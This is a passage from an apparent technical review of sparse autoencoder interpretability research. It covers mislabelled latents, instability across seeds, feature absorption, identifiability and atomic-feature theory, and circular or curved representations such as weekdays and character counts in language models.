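Chanin couldn't check auto-interpretability in this way, because artificial features have no meaning in words. The auto-interpretability score is stable when repeated, but an arbitrary function of the latents could be stable too. The score does reflect real differences between units. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, reports an average of 0.87 for neurons in a model that allows only a few to be active at once, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model with the same loss. But a unit can score highly even when its description is wrong in an important way.

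### A coffee latent that fires on coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and the descriptions a language model had written for their latents. Some of the descriptions were accurate. A latent in layer 18 described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" changed from a margarita to coffee.

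A latent in layer 29 had the description "references to coffee" but fired on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed it, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The activations and the intervention agree with each other here, so the latent may well be a feature in the full sense, but of a string of letters and not of a drink. Other descriptions failed in similar ways:

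| Description | What the latent did |
|---|---|
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | Fired on "mor", as in "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Also fired on "exposure" in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Fired after "cup of", including "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone |
| Climate change and its impacts | Fired on 96.67% of all tokens |

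A standard auto-interpretability test would probably miss the coffin problem, just as a test against random text could miss a wrong description of the Colorado neuron. Adding passages about funerals to the test would expose the error.

Similar latents were also hard to tell apart by their descriptions. Ronge and colleagues found five latents in layer 18 whose descriptions mentioned coffee or cafés, and chose ten terms to suit each description. After rescaling, the intended latent responded most strongly for only two of the five sets of terms. Someone who used these descriptions to choose a latent for monitoring or steering the model could easily pick the wrong one.

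The researchers selected these examples, so we can't tell from them how common such errors are. But the examples do show that people should test a description on cases chosen to disprove it before relying on it for anything important.

### What passing or failing a null model shows

If latents from random networks score as well as latents from trained networks, a high score isn't evidence that a latent reflects something learned. Suppose that 90% of latents from trained networks score above 0.8, and so do 85% of latents from random networks. A score above 0.8 then multiplies the odds that a latent came from a trained network by only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. The latent may still reflect something learned, but the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as the entropy measure or an intervention.

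A method may also fail a sanity check because the test data are too simple. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation test with images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the relevant object for a trained network but not for a random one. When an image contains only one object, a map that outlines everything looks the same as one that outlines only the relevant object. Scoring latents on ordinary text has a similar weakness, because a latent for a word and a latent for an idea often fire in the same places.

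If the trained version clearly beats the baseline, something learned contributes to the score. Beating a random network suggests that the model's training matters, while beating a frozen random encoder suggests that the SAE's own training matters. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that the two comparisons challenge different sources of apparent interpretability.

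Neither comparison checks the label or shows that the model uses the latent. The "coff" latent could beat both baselines and still have the wrong label. Lamsiyah and colleagues count predictions on new positive and negative examples as moderate evidence for a latent's description. They give a stronger grade only to tests that include counterexamples and similar latents. For a claim about how the model works, they also ask for interventions that control for the SAE's reconstruction error. Replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction changes both the chosen latent and everything the SAE failed to reproduce.

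## Whether sparse autoencoders recover one true set of features

An SAE can beat every random baseline and still be only one of many dictionaries that describe the activations equally well. Its latents would then reflect something real about the network, but it would be wrong to call them *the* features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be broken down further). Researchers have looked for these properties by changing details of the SAE that shouldn't matter, and by training SAEs on artificial data with known features.

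### Changing the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same MLP in Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Because latents come in no particular order, the researchers used an algorithm to match the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one, maximizing the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the reading vectors and once with the writing directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

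Two SAEs trained on the same Pythia layer with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The researchers then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer, and about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87, yet someone who trained a single SAE with another seed could have missed it.

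Even latents that two sparse autoencoders share can point in somewhat different directions. In Pythia's 768 dimensions, a cosine similarity of 0.7 is about 19 standard deviations above chance, so a match is not due to chance, but the two directions may still be 45 degrees apart.

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as SAEs got larger and rose with longer training. It was also lower for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active latents, than for SAEs trained with the usual sparsity penalty. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and compared only their writing directions. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. With more training, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at around 8%.

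The unstable latents mattered less to the model. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed. Four unstable latents together fire more often than one stable latent (0.72% against 0.44%), so the unstable latents' lower firing rate doesn't explain the difference.

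Individual unstable latents seldom recurred, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and his co-authors reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had random directions and another 20 were crowded into a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but the directions they found in the plane changed with each seed, and a given direction reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding is therefore enough to cause instability, though the researchers acknowledge that it may not cause every unstable latent in a real model.

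Hu and colleagues cite this result as an example of an explanation that may be stable at one level but unstable at a lower one. But a shared subspace is much weaker agreement than a shared direction. The unstable latents effectively occupied 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. Even a random subspace of that size contains, on average, about 60% of a vector's squared length.

Stability measures something that auto-interpretability scores miss, because few latents were stable when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. They also built a more stable SAE by pooling the latents that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Pooling makes results easier to repeat, but it can't remove errors that occur in every run.

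### Changing the size

Bricken and colleagues noticed in 2023 that latents can split as SAEs grow. One latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Leask and colleagues studied such changes by moving latents from one SAE into another, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE was missing information that the latent captures. If the error rises, the latent overlaps with those already there, and the combined SAE adds the same information twice.

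They did this with SAEs for GPT-2 that had between 768 and 98,304 latents. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's error was only 0.29 higher.

Small SAEs are therefore incomplete, but a true set of features could still exist and be too large for them. A second experiment gives more direct evidence against such a set. The team trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 writing directions of a large SAE, to rebuild each direction from a few of its own 2,304 latents. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options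 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

This is decent evidence that many latents in large SAEs are compounds, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions it was trained on. The remaining 45% could include whatever is specific to Einstein. A network might also have a separate feature for Einstein and place it near "scientist" because the two are related. The overlap wouldn't then make the Einstein feature a compound.

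### Why sparsity merges features

Leask and colleagues explain compound latents using the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, are enough to describe every combination, and a blue square activates both "blue" and "square". A larger SAE might instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time.

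The usual penalty is lower for the nine latents, just as it is lower for a single latent that represents two features that always occur together. If colour and shape have perpendicular directions and each is present at strength 1, the penalty is 2 for two separate latents and √2, or about 1.41, for a merged one.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a less obvious version of this in language models. In a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but on "short", a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with a probe for the initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Deleting the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct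 first letter. Deleting it had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the probe's direction from it.

They call this absorption, because the specific latent takes over some of the cases that the general one should detect. It is more troublesome than ordinary splitting. If "starts with L" splits into one latent for capitals and one for lowercase letters, a researcher can still find every case by using both. With absorption, the general latent looks right on most examples but has exceptions that a researcher would not expect.

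Chanin and his co-authors reproduced absorption with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent output a mixture of both features. As with the blue square, the SAE then needed only one active latent instead of two. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and wider and sparser SAEs had more of it.

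An SAE can also merge more than two features. To rebuild an activation x exactly from directions of length 1, it needs strengths that add up to at least ‖x‖, and a single latent pointing along x achieves that minimum. If the number of latents is unlimited, the penalty is therefore lowest when every direction in which an activation points has its own latent. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives this limit and also proves that, in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when some other latent is active. This rules out having a latent for poodles alongside one that is active for all dogs. If an SAE has no general latent for dogs, the cause may be the training objective rather than the network.

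Penalty-trained SAEs were also the most stable in Gerasimov's comparison. About 81% of their latents recurred in nearly every run, against 52% for TopK at similar sparsity, although they explained less of the variance (0.83 against 0.89). An objective that rewards merging can therefore give consistent results, but the same wrong latents may recur in every run. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise warn that a latent's recurrence across runs doesn't validate its interpretation.

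### Artificial data with known features

The most direct test is to create activations from known features and see whether an SAE recovers those features. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each sample by adding up an average of 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct target of 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features were common and most were rare, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

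The SAEs found almost only the most common features, which helps reconcile these numbers. In the distribution the researchers used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. The rarest features occur in about one sample in 316,000. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a rare feature someone is looking for.

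When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none despite explaining about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. This is the more damaging result for those three designs, because rarity can't explain their failure. Korznikov and his co-authors think TopK did better because it strictly limits the number of active latents on each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

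The test is hard, however. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have dot products of about 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 add noise of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 to the reading of any other feature. About 40 absent features would then have readings above 1 by chance, twice the number of active features. By the same calculation, 64 active features in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would add noise of only about 0.29.

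TopK's success also depends on choosing k correctly, and nobody knows the correct k for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another synthetic experiment, with 128 features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when k rose from 20 to 50.

### When a sparse decomposition is unique

Mathematicians worked out when sparse decompositions are unique long before anyone applied SAEs to language models. Suppose first that we know the matrix A whose columns are the feature directions. If an activation has two codes z and z′, each with at most k nonzero strengths, then A(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. The code is therefore unique if no combination of 2k or fewer directions cancels out. To allow for small errors, the theorems require something stronger, a number γ > 0 such that

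‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries

This condition is easier to satisfy if the directions overlap little and k is small. For example, if two directions have a cosine of 0.99, v = (1, −1) has length 1.41 but Av has length 0.14, so γ can be at most 0.1. Exchanging one feature for the other then hardly changes the activation.

SAEs also have to learn A, and this requires varied data too. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionary and the same codes if four conditions hold. Both must reconstruct the activations well. Their directions must satisfy a version of the inequality for the combinations that actually occur. The strengths must vary enough, and the features must occur in enough different combinations, so no feature can appear only together with another.

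Language probably violates several of these conditions. Some features always occur with others, since every poodle is a dog and the word "short" always starts with S. Gerasimov's standard SAEs left about 11% of the variance unexplained. Some features may also occupy a plane or a curve instead of a line, and these would have no single correct direction.

Nelson et al. also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes, because some dictionaries allow two equally accurate encoders to activate different latents on the same input. This matters because researchers name latents by the inputs that activate them.

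They tried to make TopK SAEs more stable with three changes. AbsTopK allows negative strengths. The identifiable SAE, or iSAE, adds a penalty on overlap between directions that are active together. The last version also replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer over five steps. The table compares SAEs trained with different seeds. Dictionary similarity is the average cosine similarity between matched directions, and code overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

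| Design | Dictionary similarity, artificial data | Code overlap, artificial data | Dictionary similarity, Pythia-160M | Code overlap, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| iSAE | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| iSAE with five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data, the full method was almost perfectly stable, though ordinary TopK was at a disadvantage there because the data included negative strengths. On Pythia, the full method had the lowest reconstruction error of the four but was slightly less stable than TopK. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower stability to the difficulty of training the method. Alternatively, Pythia's activations may not meet the conditions of the theorem.

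### The atomic theory

The strongest case for a true set of features comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. Their postulate is that a model's representation f(x) of any text x satisfies

f(x) = A z(x)

where A has M directions of length 1, z(x) has at most K nonzero strengths, none of them negative, and A satisfies the inequality above with k = K. They call the M features atoms.

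Their first theorem is that the atoms are unique if the data are rich enough. A dictionary that reproduces every f(x) exactly cannot use fewer than K active features per text, and one with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K on some texts. A is the only solution with M directions and K active features per text, apart from reordering. The theorem doesn't exclude larger dictionaries that are equally sparse.

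"Rich enough" means that every set of K atoms occurs together in some texts, with strengths that vary freely. The theorem does not apply to the nine latents for coloured shapes because no shape has two colours, and colour and shape always have equal strength. If their strengths varied independently, no single direction could represent every blue square. But the condition is very hard to meet. With 131,072 atoms and K = 32, there are about 10¹²⁸ such sets, and many of them would be contradictory.

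The second theorem, which Peng and his co-authors call the recovery principle, concerns SAEs that are too small to hold every atom. Let pᵢ be the share of texts that contain atom i, with the atoms sorted from most to least common. An SAE with m latents, the right sparsity and a nearly optimal loss recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m), where T(m) = p₍ₘ₊₁₎ + … + p₍M₎

Here C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. If C were 5 and the frequencies beyond the first m atoms added up to 0.01, the SAE would recover every atom present in at least 5% of texts. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee covers rarer atoms. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of an atom's rank, quadrupling the SAE's size only doubles the number of atoms it is certain to recover. But in simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the guarantee covers.

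This theorem assumes that any atom sometimes occurs without any other. Hierarchies violate this assumption, so a third theorem covers families in which a parent is always active when one of its children is. It predicts that splitting is temporary as SAEs get larger. For example, a small SAE would have one latent for pets, a medium one would have latents for "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and a large one would have separate latents for pets, dogs and cats.

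Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector:

1. Many latents in a small SAE should persist in every larger one. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in all five larger SAEs, up to 131,072 latents.
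2. SAEs trained on different data should share their common atoms. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of datasets, compared with at most 15% for principal components.
3. Large SAEs should recover both parents and children. For word prefixes, cities and species, latents matched the known categories best, at every level of the hierarchy, in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

These results count against the view that larger SAEs just cut everything into finer pieces. They are compatible with the instability across seeds, since the theory guarantees agreement only on common atoms, and Gerasimov's unstable latents were rarer than the stable ones. But 70% of 4,096 is only about 2,900 latents, or 2% of the largest SAE, and the persistence test gives no evidence about the other 98%. Principal components are also a weak baseline, because they can rotate freely when the data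 vary almost equally in several directions.

The evidence that splitting is temporary is mixed. For words starting with "a", the general latent got worse as the SAE grew and then recovered, as the theory predicts. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest ones. Peng and colleagues conclude that overly strict sparsity may be the main cause of splitting, which fits the arithmetic of the blue square. They also describe the latents of smaller SAEs as "molecules" made of atoms, but they use the largest SAE's latents as the atoms, so those latents count as pure by definition. The directions for different prefixes provide more independent evidence, with a median cosine of 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the largest one.

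The atomic theory and Dorrell's analysis make different predictions for very wide SAEs. Dorrell assumes a penalty on the latents' total strength, which always rewards further merging. Peng and his co-authors assume that the data are made of atoms and that the SAE has the right limit on the number of active latents, with no penalty on their strength. So whether a wider SAE comes closer to a true set of features may depend on how it is trained.

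Even if the atomic theory is correct, it doesn't always determine a direction. When a child atom j occurs only with its parent i, the same activation can be written in many ways, because for any λ ≥ 0

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ)

Both sides have the same two features active on the same texts, but with λ = 1 the direction for "dog" becomes "dog" minus "pet". Steering with it would add the "dog" feature and remove the "pet" feature. So the third theorem guarantees only that an SAE recovers which texts activate each feature in a family, not the features' directions.

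The tests also measure agreement between SAEs, not whether the model uses their latents. Two SAEs could both learn a latent for tennis only because tennis is a common topic in the data. An embedding is the model's final output, so no later layer uses it, and these experiments can't show that the model computes with any of the atoms. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on residual streams next.

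## Days of the week and other features that are not single directions

The atomic theory, like SAEs in general, assumes that each feature lies along one straight line. This suits variables that are present to some degree, but the days of the week form a cycle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days in a circle. Later studies found curves for colours, ages and the number of characters in a line of text. If a model computes with such a curve, the feature is not a single direction.

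### Adding three days

Suppose a model places the seven days evenly round a circle, with day k at

(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

and Monday as k = 0. Monday is then (1, 0), Thursday is (−0.90, 0.43) and Saturday is (−0.22, −0.97). Adding three days turns every point by 6π/7, or about 154 degrees:

(x, y) → (−0.90x − 0.43y, 0.43x − 0.90y)

This moves Monday to Thursday, and it moves Saturday to (0.62, 0.78), which is Tuesday. The same rule works for every day, including those where the count runs into the next week.

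No single direction can replace the circle. Projecting onto the horizontal axis gives 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. Steering with a fixed vector doesn't work either. The vector that takes Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43), and adding it to Saturday gives (−2.12, −0.54), which is far outside the circle and closest in angle to Friday.

A model could also give each day its own on-off direction and learn a table of 49 answers, one for each combination of seven days and seven shifts. Both methods give the right answers, so only experiments can show which one a model uses.

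### Features that can't be split

Any two directions span a plane, so researchers need a way to tell one two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features. Engels and his co-authors call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. The latitude and longitude of a place, for example, might be independent. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible. On the circle of days, the two coordinates depend on each other, since a horizontal coordinate of 1 means the vertical coordinate must be 0.

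Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so the team used two scores. The first is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and is zero if they are independent. The second is the largest share of points that lie very close to a single straight line. If two equally common features never occur together, that share is at least half. With seven equally common days on a circle, a line can pass through at most two of the points, so the share is 2/7, or 29%.

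Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping SAE latents whose writing directions had high cosine similarity. They expected an SAE to cover an irreducible plane with many overlapping latents, because using only two would require both to be active almost all the time. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted them. In GPT-2, three groups formed circles, one each for days, months and years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on a combination of the two scores. The team found few other examples they could interpret, and didn't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

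### Calendar arithmetic in Mistral and Llama

Engels and his colleagues next asked whether models use the circles. They gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and counted the correct answers:

| Model | Weekday problems (of 49) | Month problems (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right. GPT-2 therefore has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, which is one reason not to assume that a model with such a shape performs the matching calculation.

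In Mistral and Llama, the researchers fitted a plane in which the day or month named in the prompt lay on a circle. Within that plane, they moved the activation to a different day's position, and they replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and concluded that Mistral encodes the day in the angle around the circle.

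A plane fitted to labelled prompts could be an artefact of the fitting, so the researchers repeated the test in Mistral with the plane they had found from SAE latents. At layer 8, intervening with the SAE plane made the new answer more likely than the old one by an average logit difference of 2.01 (odds of about 7 to 1), compared with 2.58 (about 13 to 1) for the fitted plane. At layer 6, the same SAE plane still gave a difference of 2.32, but the same fitted plane left the two answers about equally likely.

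This is good evidence that the models read the day or month from the plane, but it doesn't show that they rotate it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, which also has the circles, works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition. August becomes 8, the sum is 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The model uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Engels's interventions would succeed under this account too, because moving the activation from August to September would change the 8 to a 9.

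It is also unclear whether the circle is continuous. In Mistral, Engels and his co-authors found that "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday, as if the angle measured time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes this interpretation. It reports that context shifts the activations as a whole without rotating them along the ring, and that the arcs between weekdays don't causally encode the time of day or represent uncertainty between days. The model may represent the weekdays as seven separate positions in a plane, and the points between them may have no meaning.

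### Counting the characters in a line

The best evidence that a model computes with a curve comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

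A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), but the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 followed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Both findings can be true, just as height alone tells you how far you are along a spiral staircase even though most of the movement is sideways. Many studies would have stopped at the probe result and reported a "character count direction".

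A curve has two advantages over a line here. To keep 150 counts far enough apart along one line, the model would need very long vectors for the high counts. It can also rotate a curve. As a simplified example, suppose that count c sits on a circle at angle αc and line width k at angle αk, with α small enough that the whole range fits well within one turn. An attention head that rotates the count by αm and takes the dot product gets

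cos(α(c + m − k))

which is greatest when k − c = m, that is, when m characters remain. If both numbers lay on a single line, the head could only multiply them, and the product ck has no such peak.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads whose weights do this to the real curve. Each head has a different offset. The model needs several heads because one alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

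They also intervened on the count. In one prompt, the line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", would have exceeded the limit of 50. They replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count, only within the six dimensions, and this was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Understanding the mechanism also helped them find a way to make the model err. Some of the counting heads respond to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes, and inserting "@@" into ordinary prose disrupted the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

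### How an SAE covers a curve

The researchers found the curve using a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. Ten of its latents each fired over a limited range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. At a count of 50, the latents for both of these ranges are active, and their relative strengths indicate the position.

An SAE tends to divide up a curve like this because adding latents reduces the sparsity penalty, which grows with the sum of the latents' strengths. To rebuild a point halfway between two neighbouring latents on a circle of radius 1, the strengths must add up to 1.41 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24, so each increase helps less. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs of these three sizes on a circle and found that covering it with more local latents slightly lowered the total loss. However,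 larger dictionaries don't always divide a curve more finely. Gurnee and co-authors found that crosscoders of different sizes divided the character count in nearly the same way.

<br>

Interpreting each latent separately produces a list of detectors in Haiku, such as one for "35 to 55 characters" and another for "45 to 65 characters". These descriptions are accurate about when the latents fire, but nothing special happens in the model at 35 or 55. The list also leaves out the order of the latents and the distances between them, which the attention heads rely on. Amplifying one latent won't reliably increase the count, because it can push the activation off the curve. Gurnee and her colleagues call the unnecessary complexity of such a description a "complexity tax". T-Tech's replication on open models, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, reports that automatically written labels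 for SAE latents often miss what the latents do in counting.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for the same problem in Llama 3.1 8B, using five kinds of SAE. The SAEs spread each curve over a larger, partly redundant set of latents than the ideal, which would be a small fixed group spanning the subspace that contains the curve. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on every tenth year and others indicated the decade. A label such as "years ending in 7" would be correct for a latent of the first kind, but it would not show that the latent supplies one digit of a larger variable. The researchers suggest that curves may also explain some of SAEs' instability, since many sets of local latents can cover the same curve.

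Their results also show a weakness in Engels's method of grouping latents by cosine similarity. On the circle of days, Monday and Thursday have a cosine of −0.90, so this method can connect them only through the days in between. Bhalla and colleagues found that cosine similarity failed to separate the groups for three known curves (colours, days and temperatures). Measures of whether latents tend to fire together or separately worked better.

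### The shape an encoder assumes

Even before training, the design of an SAE limits which concepts a single latent can isolate. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out these limits for several designs. In a ReLU SAE, latent i fires when

wᵢ · x + bᵢ > 0

which covers everything on one side of a flat boundary. A single day on the circle is easy to isolate in this way, because a straight line can cut off one corner of a heptagon. A concept at the centre of the circle is impossible to isolate, since any half-plane that contains the centre also contains some of the days. JumpReLU, a variant with a learned threshold, has the same limit.

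In a TopK SAE, the region where a latent fires also depends on the other latents, and concepts are separated by angle. This is more flexible, but the number of active latents, k, is the same for every input, so the method relies on the assumption that every concept needs the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and his co-authors tested both limits on artificial clusters. They scored latents by F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. In a second test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension.

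Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance from a learned point. Its best latents scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. But SpaDE relies on its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and they don't claim that it is the best design for every purpose. Since they built the artificial clusters to violate the standard assumptions, we can't infer from the results how often real features violate them. Still, if an SAE has no latent for some concept, the model may represent the concept in a shape that the SAE can't isolate.

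### Weak and strong forms of the feature hypothesis

How much curved features matter depends on which version of the feature hypothesis one holds. Cases such as disc ownership in Othello-GPT support the weak version, that some variables are represented as directions. Researchers often combine the strong version, that every variable is represented this way, with the claim that each direction has one meaning. If both were true, every variable would be an atom, and a large enough catalogue of latents would describe the model completely. Few researchers defend this view outright, but a plan to list all of a model's features and check each one for danger depends on something close to it.

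Whether a model stores a variable along one direction is a separate question from whether that variable has a meaning in terms of the text. A model might use one direction to count how many times an internal procedure has repeated, and nobody could label that direction by reading the passages that activate it. The day of the week has an obvious meaning but may occupy a plane rather than a single direction.

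Defenders of linear representations can reply, much as Olah did, that a plane is still a linear subspace. Linear probes can read the two coordinates of a circle, and distributed alignment search can swap them. Engels and his co-authors agree and say they object only to the claim that features are one-dimensional.

If we accept this reply, we can keep the methods, but we have to give up the idea of basic units that each have one meaning. We can rotate the axes of the plane freely, so neither axis means anything by itself. The reply also works only if the subspace is small. Fitting seven days into two dimensions, or 150 character counts into six, is a real finding. But finding the days in a six-dimensional subspace would be trivial, because any seven points fit into six dimensions once we subtract their average.

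### Evidence that a model uses a curve

A curve can appear in a model's activations simply because of patterns in the text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the circle of months in simple word embeddings, which learn only from how often words occur near each other. Suppose that the association between months i and j depends only on the gap between them round the calendar, and call it C(i − j). Then

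Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = λ cos(2πi/12)

with the same λ for every month, and the same holds for the sine. The two waves are therefore eigenvectors of the table of associations, with equal eigenvalues. These embeddings use the leading eigenvectors as coordinates. If the yearly waves have the largest eigenvalues, month i ends up at a point proportional to (cos 2πi/12, sin 2πi/12), which is on a circle.

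The circle remained when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) obtained the circle without a language model, using a 12-by-12 table of counts from 17 million words of Wikipedia. These results provide a null model for the shape, since the circle appears in the counts without any calendar arithmetic. A language model could still use a circle that the text produced.

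Whether a model uses a curved representation can depend on the task. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B has curved representations of numbers but largely relies on a linear one when it compares two numbers. The model encodes each number along a vector and adds the results. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that attention heads transform such curves much more in some models than in others, even where probes are about equally accurate.

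Steering along a curve is stronger evidence than finding one, but it can still be ambiguous. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve through the average activations for each answer in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday made the model favour Tuesday and then Wednesday, while a straight path tended to jump between answers. In the heptagon, the midpoint of the straight path is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, where there is no day. Across four tasks, outputs along the curve were on average 2.8 times closer than those along the straight path to the outputs the model gives without intervention.

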